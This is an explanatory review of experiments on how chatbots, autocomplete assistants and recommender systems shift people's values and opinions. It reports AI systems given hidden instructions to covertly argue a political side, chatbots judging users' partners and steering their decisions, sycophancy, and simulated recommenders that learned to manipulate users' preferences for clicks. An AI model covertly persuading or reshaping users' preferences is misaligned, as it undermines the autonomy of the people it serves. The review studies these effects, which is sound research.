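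AI came in only in the second round, when 150 people discussed their dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. A hidden prompt instructed the model to act as a "thinking partner". The prompt named no values and barred the model from advocating any or recommending a course of action. Every conversation opened with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing, so that participants wouldn't begin by revealing a leaning for the model to agree with. The other 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had assembled from the same three models' output. It restated considerations already in the Reddit post, and readers couldn't reply to it.

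### Scoring personal focus

The main outcome was a single score for how much someone prioritises the personal side of Schwartz's circle over the social side:

Personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement, CO is conservation and ST is self-transcendence. Each is a centred score, so it shows how a person rates those values compared with her own average. Each multiplier is the number of questionnaire items for that group of values in one round. A positive result means she puts personal values above social ones, and a negative result means the reverse.

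Suppose a woman's ratings average 4.00 across all 19 items in the first round. After talking with a chatbot, she rates self-enhancement 0.7 points higher and everything else the same. Her overall average rises to 4.11.

| | Raw rating before | Centred before | Raw rating after | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.1 | 0.10 | 4.1 | −0.01 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.4 | −0.60 | 4.1 | −0.01 |
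| Conservation | 3.9 | −0.10 | 3.9 | −0.21 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.5 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 0.39 |

Before the conversation, the personal half of the formula gives (0.4 − 1.8) / 7 = −0.20 and the social half gives (−0.5 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.20, so her personal focus is −0.40. Afterwards the halves are −0.01 and 0.09, so her personal focus is −0.10. She has moved 0.30 points towards the personal side.

Her centred self-transcendence score fell from 0.50 to 0.39 only because of centring. Centring doesn't affect her personal focus, because it subtracts the same number from both halves of the formula, which cancels out. Her raw ratings would give the same −0.40 and −0.10.

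### A shift that faded by the next task

Before using any AI, all four groups leaned slightly towards the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, the groups that talked with a chatbot had moved towards the personal side compared with the group that read the fixed text. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). The three models didn't differ significantly from one another.

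These effects are about as large as those in the experiments Russo and colleagues reviewed, in which psychologists tried to change people's values. But these effects were much shorter-lived. In the third round, which took most people about six minutes, participants considered a new dilemma without AI. By the end of that round, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08.

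About a third of that fall came from the comparison group, whose personal focus kept rising. The rest came from the chatbot groups moving back, though not all the way to where they had started, so giving advice on several dilemmas of this kind may make people a little more focused on the personal side even without a chatbot. It's also unclear whether the effect wore off with time or the new dilemma displaced it by bringing other values to mind.

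Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, whose centred score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the control group. The centred score for self-transcendence fell, but mostly because, as in the example, the average subtracted from it rose. In raw ratings, the chatbot groups' concern for others dropped by 0.01 to 0.20 points, while their average rating across all values rose by 0.07 to 0.26. So people rated success and status more highly but cared about others nearly as much as before.

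People's opinions of the chatbot did not reliably predict how far they shifted. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, trustworthiness and the quality of its replies. Together these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which is within what chance could produce. With 150 people, the study could have missed a modest link. But it doesn't support the idea that users who don't like the chatbot are safe from this kind of influence, or that a company could detect it from satisfaction scores.

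### Was it attention?

The timing of the result fits what activation predicts, and participants would have struggled to guess the result. Rahman and colleagues had told them that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and the prompt mentioned no values. Still, the experiment can't show that selective attention caused the shift, because the researchers compared the wording and length of the conversations but didn't measure how much each chatbot said about personal and social considerations.

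They suspect that the models' training determined the direction of the shift. Audits have repeatedly found that commercial models express values typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which put relatively more weight on achievement and autonomy. That would explain why models from three companies shifted values in the same direction, but so would anything else the three conversations had in common.

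People in the chatbot groups typically spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with 9 in the comparison group, and thinking about someone's career for several extra minutes might raise anyone's interest in success. The chatbots could also bring up considerations that weren't in the Reddit post, which the fixed text never did. Limiting the chatbots to what was in the post and matching the comparison group's reading time would help separate these explanations.

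Everyone in the study, including the comparison group, read some AI-written text, so the 0.31 to 0.43 points measure what a conversation adds to reading. The study doesn't show how either compares with having no AI. It also covers only one session in one country, relies on self-reported values, and uses other people's problems rather than the participants' own.

There is little other evidence about neutral chatbots. Rahman and colleagues cite *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) as showing that a model told to stay neutral can still move people's preferences, but the study is weak support for that claim. In it, 336 Americans discussed the defence budget with a chatbot. One version was told to argue for more spending, another for less, and a third to stay balanced. People who used the balanced version lowered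 their preferred spending by 0.25 points on an eight-point scale. This change wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

### Finishing people's sentences

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the advice people wrote shared more vocabulary with the AI replies they had received than with replies the same model had given someone else about the same dilemma. The longest run of shared words averaged only one or two, leaving out common words such as "the", so people weren't copying the replies. Those who borrowed more words didn't shift their priorities more, so borrowing doesn't explain the shift in this study. Other experiments have examined the effect of an AI system supplying whole phrases.

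In the first major study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, which offered to continue the text whenever they paused for about a second and a half. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side.

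People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its position in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Haste explains only part of the change in what people wrote, because even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned towards the assistant's position.

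Some of the same researchers followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives details of both experiments.

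In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing and offered phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept with the tab key. Others read the assistant's arguments as a list before they began, and a third group had no help. People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had no help. A typical undecided person would have moved about halfway from 3, "not sure", to 4, which is one step towards "yes".

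The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. The AI assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", which the assistant continued by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked participants about their attitudes weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person changed. Participants who had an assistant moved towards its position, while the others didn't change.

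### Is this still a kind of argument?

A suggested sentence about cruel and unusual punishment is an argument, but the assistant doesn't address it to the user or try to convince her. It offers her something to say, and she makes the case herself to an imagined reader.

People who read a list of the same kind of arguments changed their views less than people who wrote with the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. But people read the list once, before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing at the cursor while the other group was working out what to think. So the difference could come partly from how much attention people paid to the arguments.

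About 30% of the assistant group in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, so they never put the assistant's words into their essays. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted as well, but Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, said that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could mean only that the average shift remains when these people are included. If the average also shifted among these people alone, then reading the suggestions was enough to cause some of the effect.

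In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions influence people's thinking. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an assistant like the one in the 2023 experiment. Many said that when they paused to think, a suggestion would appear and they would start judging it instead of finishing their own thought. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." If they broadly agreed with the suggestion, they tended to accept it and then add examples from their own lives. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

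The researchers then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. The odds that it appeared in the text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. If a topic would otherwise have had a 20% chance of appearing, its chance would rise to about 50% for the whole essay and 29% for the text the person typed.

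These odds overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person had already written. Someone who began writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

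An autocomplete tool both draws attention to certain ideas and provides the words for them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause, and mentioned three possibilities. People might adjust their attitudes to fit what they had written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They might infer their attitudes from their own writing, as self-perception theory holds. Or the one-sided ideas might be the easiest to recall when they took the survey. This last explanation is close to value activation, and suggests that the effect would fade quickly. An attitude inferred from one's own essay might last longer. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't help distinguish between these explanations.

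### Why warnings failed

Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant. According to Science News, about three quarters of those with an assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant noticed its slant, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

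Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would reduce the shift, as similar warnings have sometimes helped against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some people before the writing task and told others about the bias right after it. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The experiment showed no sign of a large benefit, though it might have missed a small one.

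Yet warnings sometimes work against AI persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had first read that it was biased against their side. Two differences from autocomplete might explain this. The warning gave people a partisan reason to resist, and the chatbot then openly disagreed with them, so they knew which statements to distrust. Someone writing with autocomplete has to pick the assistant's ideas out of an essay that is mostly her own.

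The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest another reason. Participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion, and many did, but they could judge only the ideas that appeared. A warning to be careful may lead someone to check each suggestion for accuracy and fairness, but every suggestion can pass that check even when the selection as a whole is one-sided. Naaman asks AI for help only after he has written down his own thoughts.

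### Does a shift of a few minutes matter?

Neither line of research shows a lasting change in values. Rahman and colleagues measured values and found a change that was gone by the next task. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes to single issues, which can change while values stay the same. The results also don't look like amplification, because the chatbots moved people in a common direction and the writing assistants moved them towards whichever side the researchers had chosen.

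A change that lasts a few minutes could still affect what someone does if she makes a decision in those minutes. People often consult a chatbot because they are about to decide something. If the woman with the job offer accepts it straight after the conversation, she will still have to move, even if her priorities are back to normal by that evening.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 people have an offer like hers and would otherwise split evenly. If personal focus alone determined their decisions, a shift of d = 0.45 would raise the number who accept from 50 to about 67. But real decisions also depend on money, family and much else. If personal focus had a correlation of 0.3 with people's inclination to accept, and the link were causal, the number would rise only to about 55.

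Five extra acceptances in a hundred is a modest effect, and many other things, such as a friend's remark or a film, can have a similar one by bringing a value to mind just before a decision. Those influences largely cancel out across a population because they push different people in different directions, but the effects of the most popular chatbots won't cancel out if they all push the same way.

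However, people rarely make their biggest decisions within minutes of a single conversation. Someone who waits a day may escape the effect, unless she consults the chatbot again before deciding. Quick decisions, such as how to answer a relative who has asked for money, are more likely to be affected. The influence could also help some people, such as a carer who has neglected his own interests for years and might decide better after a conversation that reminds him of them. The experiment does not show whether people's priorities were wiser before the conversation or after it.

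A brief shift could also mislead software that asks people about their values to serve them better. Rahman and colleagues point out that a chatbot that profiles a user's values at the end of a conversation may partly record the conversation's effect on her. They suggest asking before the conversation or checking again later.

All of this assumes that the shift carries over into choices, which nobody has tested. Participants wrote 200 pieces of advice just before the questionnaire that detected the shift, but Rahman and colleagues didn't score whether they told the person in the dilemma to take the job or stay, or to follow the stepfather's wishes or ignore them. If participants who had talked with a chatbot were more likely to advise putting one's own interests first, that would be the first sign that a few minutes of conversation is enough to affect choices.

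## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside the laboratory?

People's values form over years, but researchers have seldom followed AI users for more than a few weeks. The moral judgments that Teng and colleagues measured still differed after two weeks, while the value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured had largely moved back by the next task. Neither result shows how five years of daily use would affect what someone cares about, because a change that lasts two weeks may later fade, and changes too small to detect after one conversation may add up over many.

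Most of these experiments also assign participants a chatbot and a topic. Researchers recruit them from online panels, pay them, and question them soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, people pick their own chatbot, ask about whatever they like, and stop when it annoys them. They also hear from their partners, their colleagues and the news, any of which could cancel out the chatbot's influence. And they might never raise the subject on which it could influence them.

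But choice can also increase AI's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If people choose this way in daily life, more of them will end up with a sycophantic chatbot than in an experiment that assigns equal numbers to each type.

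### Eight weeks of covert argument

The largest test of persuasion in ordinary use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone version, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. About 4,400 signed up. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 of them entered the main experiment, which ran for eight weeks from August 2026. It had three groups:

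- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their mind about basic income.

The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to mention the subject only once per conversation, briefly, and only where it came up naturally. For example, if a man asked for help with his budget after losing his job, the chatbot could help him and then add a sentence or two about basic income.

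Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot. The covert chatbot changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

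One reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention. This was even though the researchers added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page halfway through the study to create more chances.

Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who heard the intended argument because of the hidden instructions. They divided the overall effect, 0.034, by the share of people in this group, 51%, which gives about 0.07. They then repeated the calculation for people who had talked about a suitable subject shortly before the final survey.

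| What people experienced | Effect in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the covert chatbot | 0.034 | 9% |
| Reached by its argument | 0.068 | 19% |
| Reached, with an opening in the last seven days | 0.087 | 24% |
| Reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 39% |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 | 100% |

The third and fourth rows are consistent with an effect that fades within days, but they are only suggestive, because people who discuss money or work the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. If the effect does fade that quickly, timing partly explains the gap between 1 point and 21, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes and that of the covert remarks up to eight weeks later. Nobody knows how much of the 21-point effect would have remained after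 a similar delay. The researchers had planned another survey after four more weeks but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

Even the most recent covert remarks had well under half the effect of the open conversation, probably because they were slight. The sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A bolder chatbot might have persuaded more people, but its attempts would also have been easier to notice. Even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the service biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it as much as other participants did during the experiment.

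This is good evidence against the fear that a company could change its users' political opinions with a few lines of hidden instructions. It is weaker evidence about values, because all three survey questions concerned basic income or a guaranteed income. Someone can turn against the policy because they now think it is unaffordable, while still caring about the poor as much as before.

Values also come up more often than any one policy does. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it can be raised in many contexts, yet economic problems appeared in only 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. A chatbot could give a little more weight to achievement than to loyalty whenever someone asked for advice about a job, a friend or a parent. Velez and colleagues point out, though, that a slant across many topics would also give outside auditors more chances to detect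 it.

### Would small influences add up?

Whether a small influence matters in the long run depends on how much of it survives until the next one. Suppose a chatbot shifts someone by an amount s each week, and a fraction f of any earlier shift survives from one week to the next. Right after the nth week's conversation, the total shift is:

Total = s × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

If nothing fades, f is 1 and the total is just n × s. With an invented weekly shift of 0.05 standard deviations, the totals would be:

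| Share surviving each week | After 8 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 82% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 2.60 |

With any steady fading, the total levels off. A person who stopped using the chatbot would then drift back.

The 82% comes from a shorter experiment that Velez and colleagues ran on the same service before the main one. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine, when it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect shrank by roughly 18% a week, though the later figures are imprecise.

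The effects on different parts of people's opinion didn't all fade at the same rate. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had heard the one-sided case were still less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful. Their overall view of whether social media does more good than harm had barely changed in the first place. So the chatbot changed people's beliefs about the evidence more than their evaluation of social media, and that evaluation is closer to a value.

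Other evidence suggests that a conversation can affect political opinions for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The attempts to weaken views made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, while the attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This doesn't fit the idea that AI mainly hardens existing positions, but losing confidence in a policy view isn't a change of values.

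In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, seven weekly surveys found no significant effect and no clear upward trend. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Even they averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so any influence had little chance to build up. The formula also assumes that every conversation has the same effect, but an argument may lose force once someone has heard it several times.

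### Looking for value change in real conversations

Another approach is to study the conversations people already have with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. The paper uses "values" in Schwartz's sense.

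Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might falsely convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might write a public comment for her that misstates her position, so that she acts against her values. Or it might subtly pressure her to accept that economic needs should come first, even though she knows the forest is ecologically important, so that her value judgment is no longer her own.

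Transcripts can't show for certain what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured risk. They use the term "value judgment distortion potential" for cases where a user relies on the AI to make moral judgments or to interpret her own values, so that its values could override hers. In a mild case, she occasionally asks for its opinion, while in a severe one she does so systematically and might say that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

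In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked the chatbot questions about their romantic relationships, such as "am I wrong", sometimes for more than 200 exchanges. The chatbot called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do without asking what they wanted from love or commitment. Some users ended relationships based on these judgments. In conversations of this general kind, almost all users had asked for the moral judgment.

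Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) and involving actions in about 270 (0.018%). Some users had adopted conspiracy theories and confronted the supposed conspirators. Others had sent a message the chatbot wrote and come back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases involving value judgments.

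That zero is weak evidence that users' value judgments were not distorted. A reader can spot a false belief in a transcript by comparing it with the facts, but to spot a distorted value judgment they would need to know what the user valued beforehand. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. They relied on users expressing regret or otherwise recognising the problem before the conversation ended, and many people who regret a judgment would never tell the chatbot.

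Lasting value change is even harder to find this way, because someone whose values have changed would judge the result by her new values and might not regret it. If months of conversation had led the woman in the forest example to put prosperity above nature, she would probably thank the chatbot for clarifying things.

Equally, a conversation can be high-risk without changing anyone's values. A man may ask a chatbot a hundred times whether his girlfriend treated him badly and let it decide, while his own standard of loyalty stays the same.

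### Why approval and rising numbers are hard to interpret

Regret also seems uncommon when people rate a conversation. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave lower ratings than average when a value judgment or an action showed signs of actual distortion. This second set therefore apparently contained some distorted value judgments, although the main sample had none.

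The ratings don't prove that people prefer to hand over their judgment. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a person's approval could reflect a good answer to something else she asked. Nobody knows how she would have rated a reply that asked what she wanted.

Risky conversations became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Personal topics became more common, but that can't fully explain the increase, because risk also rose within those topics. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, in which case the risky share could have risen among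 rated conversations without rising across all use.

### Weeks and months with a companion

In a trial, researchers can ask people what they value before they start using a chatbot, which transcripts can't reveal. Several teams have followed people who talked with a chatbot repeatedly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial for this purpose. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it warmer, with more jokes, claimed feelings and interest in the user, or colder and more formal. 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

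After four weeks, people who used the warmer versions were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in having an AI companion in future than people who used the colder ones. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. Neither difference appeared a month after a single conversation. Some changes may therefore require repeated use, which is a reason to distrust short experiments that find no effect.

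Enjoyment alone doesn't explain the wish for a companion. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in habit and addiction, in which people go on wanting something they like less and less. They found no benefit to emotional or social health.

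Wanting an AI companion is a preference. It might lead someone to care less about friendship with people, or it might arise because they care about friendship and lack it. Kirk and colleagues didn't report a measure of values that could distinguish these possibilities.

Related work has the same gap. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or doing an activity without AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues, had 992 people ask for advice daily over five days and tested whether it mattered if the model had information about them. The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, about a year apart.

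| Study | Length | Random assignment | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 days | Yes | How people sought advice and shared information |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Yes | Social health and relationships |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Yes | Sources of advice, humility, feeling understood |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Yes | Attachment, beliefs about AI, well-being |
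| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Yes | Opinion on basic income |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About 12 months | No | Well-being |

The year-long study found that sustained use of AI companions predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people may turn to chatbots because they have become lonely. Of the randomized trials, the one by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in a social attitude, finding a small drop in satisfaction with other people. None of the trials has a general values questionnaire among its main outcomes. Adding one to the start and end of a four-week trial would take each participant only a few minutes.

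### What television did

Researchers have studied television for longer. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes a half-hour programme that used a method Milton Rokeach had earlier used on students. In February 1979, stations in one part of Washington State broadcast it at the same time on all three main commercial networks, while a comparison city did not receive it. The presenters told viewers how Americans ranked their values and suggested that people who rank freedom high and equality low care more about their own freedom than about other people's. The programme also promoted "a world of beauty", a value connected with protecting the environment.

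People who watched the broadcast without interruption came to rank equality and a world of beauty higher. When organisations working for related causes wrote to ask for money two to three months later, these viewers also gave more than people who hadn't watched. So a short broadcast appears to have changed people's values themselves and, weeks later, their behaviour. Chatbot experiments have mostly not tested for either effect. However, viewers decided for themselves whether to watch to the end, and those who did may have been more receptive to the message.

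Unlike the programme, cable television in rural India was not designed to change values. In a study published in 2009, the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed Indian women for three years, during which cable reached some of their villages for the first time. Popular serials showed city women who had more education, smaller families and more say at home than most women in these villages. After cable arrived, women became less likely to call it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more independence and had fewer children.

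Cable companies didn't choose villages at random, so a village that got cable might have been modernising anyway. Jensen and Oster checked whether attitudes were already changing differently in those villages and concluded that this didn't explain the results. They measured attitudes and behaviour, so their study doesn't directly prove a shift on Schwartz's circle. But views on violence, daughters and women's independence changed together, as did family size, which is harder to dismiss as a passing survey answer.

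The Indian study makes it more plausible that AI could change values lastingly, because it suggests that a medium can alter broad social attitudes without arguing for anything. The serials showed viewers many hours of an unfamiliar way of life, so a chatbot might have its largest effects on users whose surroundings differ most from the assumptions in its advice. Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from American adults, who may be among the least likely to change.

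AI may also have less effect than television serials did. A whole village could watch the same serial and discuss it the next day, so a woman who changed her mind could see her neighbours changing theirs. A chatbot talks with each person in private and often reflects their own views back to them. Most requests are also about practical matters. Software alone accounted for around 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

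Jensen and Oster could estimate the effect of cable television because some villages had it and others didn't. AI has spread so quickly that researchers have had much less time to find such comparisons. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its launch, and few researchers had recorded those users' values before they started using it.

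## Do AI systems or their owners have reasons to change what people want?

The companies that brought cable television to Indian villages had no obvious interest in whether viewers came to want smaller families. A platform that earns money from clicks is in a different position, because some users click more than others, and a user who changes may become more profitable. AI could change what people want in three ways:

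- The change could be a side effect. A feed shows a man cookery videos because he clicks on them, and he takes up cooking, though the system's score never depended on that.
- The change could be useful to an optimizer, which is a procedure that keeps adjusting a system to raise some score. If people who have changed produce a higher score, the adjustments will favour whatever changes them, even if nobody at the company has thought of it.
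- Someone could intend the change. A company or government might want people to care more about something and use an AI system to bring that about.

AI systems probably often change preferences as a side effect. Franklin and colleagues point out that commercial recommenders aim to change behaviour, such as what people buy and how long they stay, and that new behaviour often leads to new preferences. A side effect could go in any direction and might disappear with the next redesign, whereas a change that raises the system's score is likely to grow as the optimizer improves. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. Franklin (2022) observes in lecture slides that even unintended changes tend to suit a platform's owner, mainly by making users more predictable. An owner who notices such a change may have little reason to undo it.

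### Why clicks might reward predictability

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that social media algorithms already change people because doing so increases clicks. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can improve its score by getting better at predicting what each user will click on, or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, so an algorithm would get more clicks by moving users towards the extremes. It could do this without understanding politics, as long as its training reinforced sequences of posts that lead to more clicks later.

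Suppose a video service can show a woman either varied or narrow content, such as videos from one political camp. She clicks on varied content 50% of the time, however often she sees it. She clicks on narrow content only 40% of the time at first, but that rate rises by 5 percentage points each time she sees it, up to 90%.

| Number of showings | Chance she clicks on narrow content at this showing | Expected clicks so far: narrow | Expected clicks so far: varied |
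|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 85% | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 90% | 15.25 | 10.00 |

Suppose two systems choose content for her, and nobody has told either one to change her. A system that looks one step ahead shows her varied content every time, because she has a 50% chance of clicking on it and only a 40% chance of clicking on narrow content. A system that plans over 20 showings shows her narrow content. It loses a few clicks at the start, but narrow content will bring 15.25 clicks in all and varied content only 10.

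The result depends on how easily her tastes change. If each showing added 1 point instead of 5, narrow content would bring 9.9 clicks over 20 showings, and even the system that plans ahead would choose varied content. The example also assumes that she doesn't get bored or leave.

### What planning systems learned in simulations

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested the idea on simulated news readers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence. Their system recommended 30 articles to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The system could change readers in one way, because the researchers made left-wing and right-wing readers more likely to click on articles from their own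 side after seeing one from the other side.

The system first showed left-wing readers mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the readers' leanings. It then switched to mostly right-wing articles, which these readers rarely clicked on. By the second half, they had moved further left, and the system showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The recommendations had no such effect on centrists, and the system gave them what they already liked.

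Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a change in people's preferences is a side effect, rather than useful to the system, if training would have produced the same recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. In that world, the system would have had no reason to use a quarter of its recommendations on articles that the reader was unlikely to open.

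Tampering brought little extra reward, however. A much simpler system, which picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source was doing best, earned about as much. A company could apparently have avoided tampering while losing almost no reward, yet training repeatedly produced systems that tampered.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran a simulation in which recommenders gained more by changing users' preferences than by leaving them alone. Following Russell's premise, they made users with certain preferences more predictable than others. They scored each recommender on how well its choices suited users' preferences at the time and how well they suited users' original preferences.

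| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The system that planned ahead moved users' preferences far from where they had started and gathered them in one region. Users engaged more with what it showed them, but that content was worth about nothing by their original preferences. The system that looked one step ahead had the same effect, but weaker.

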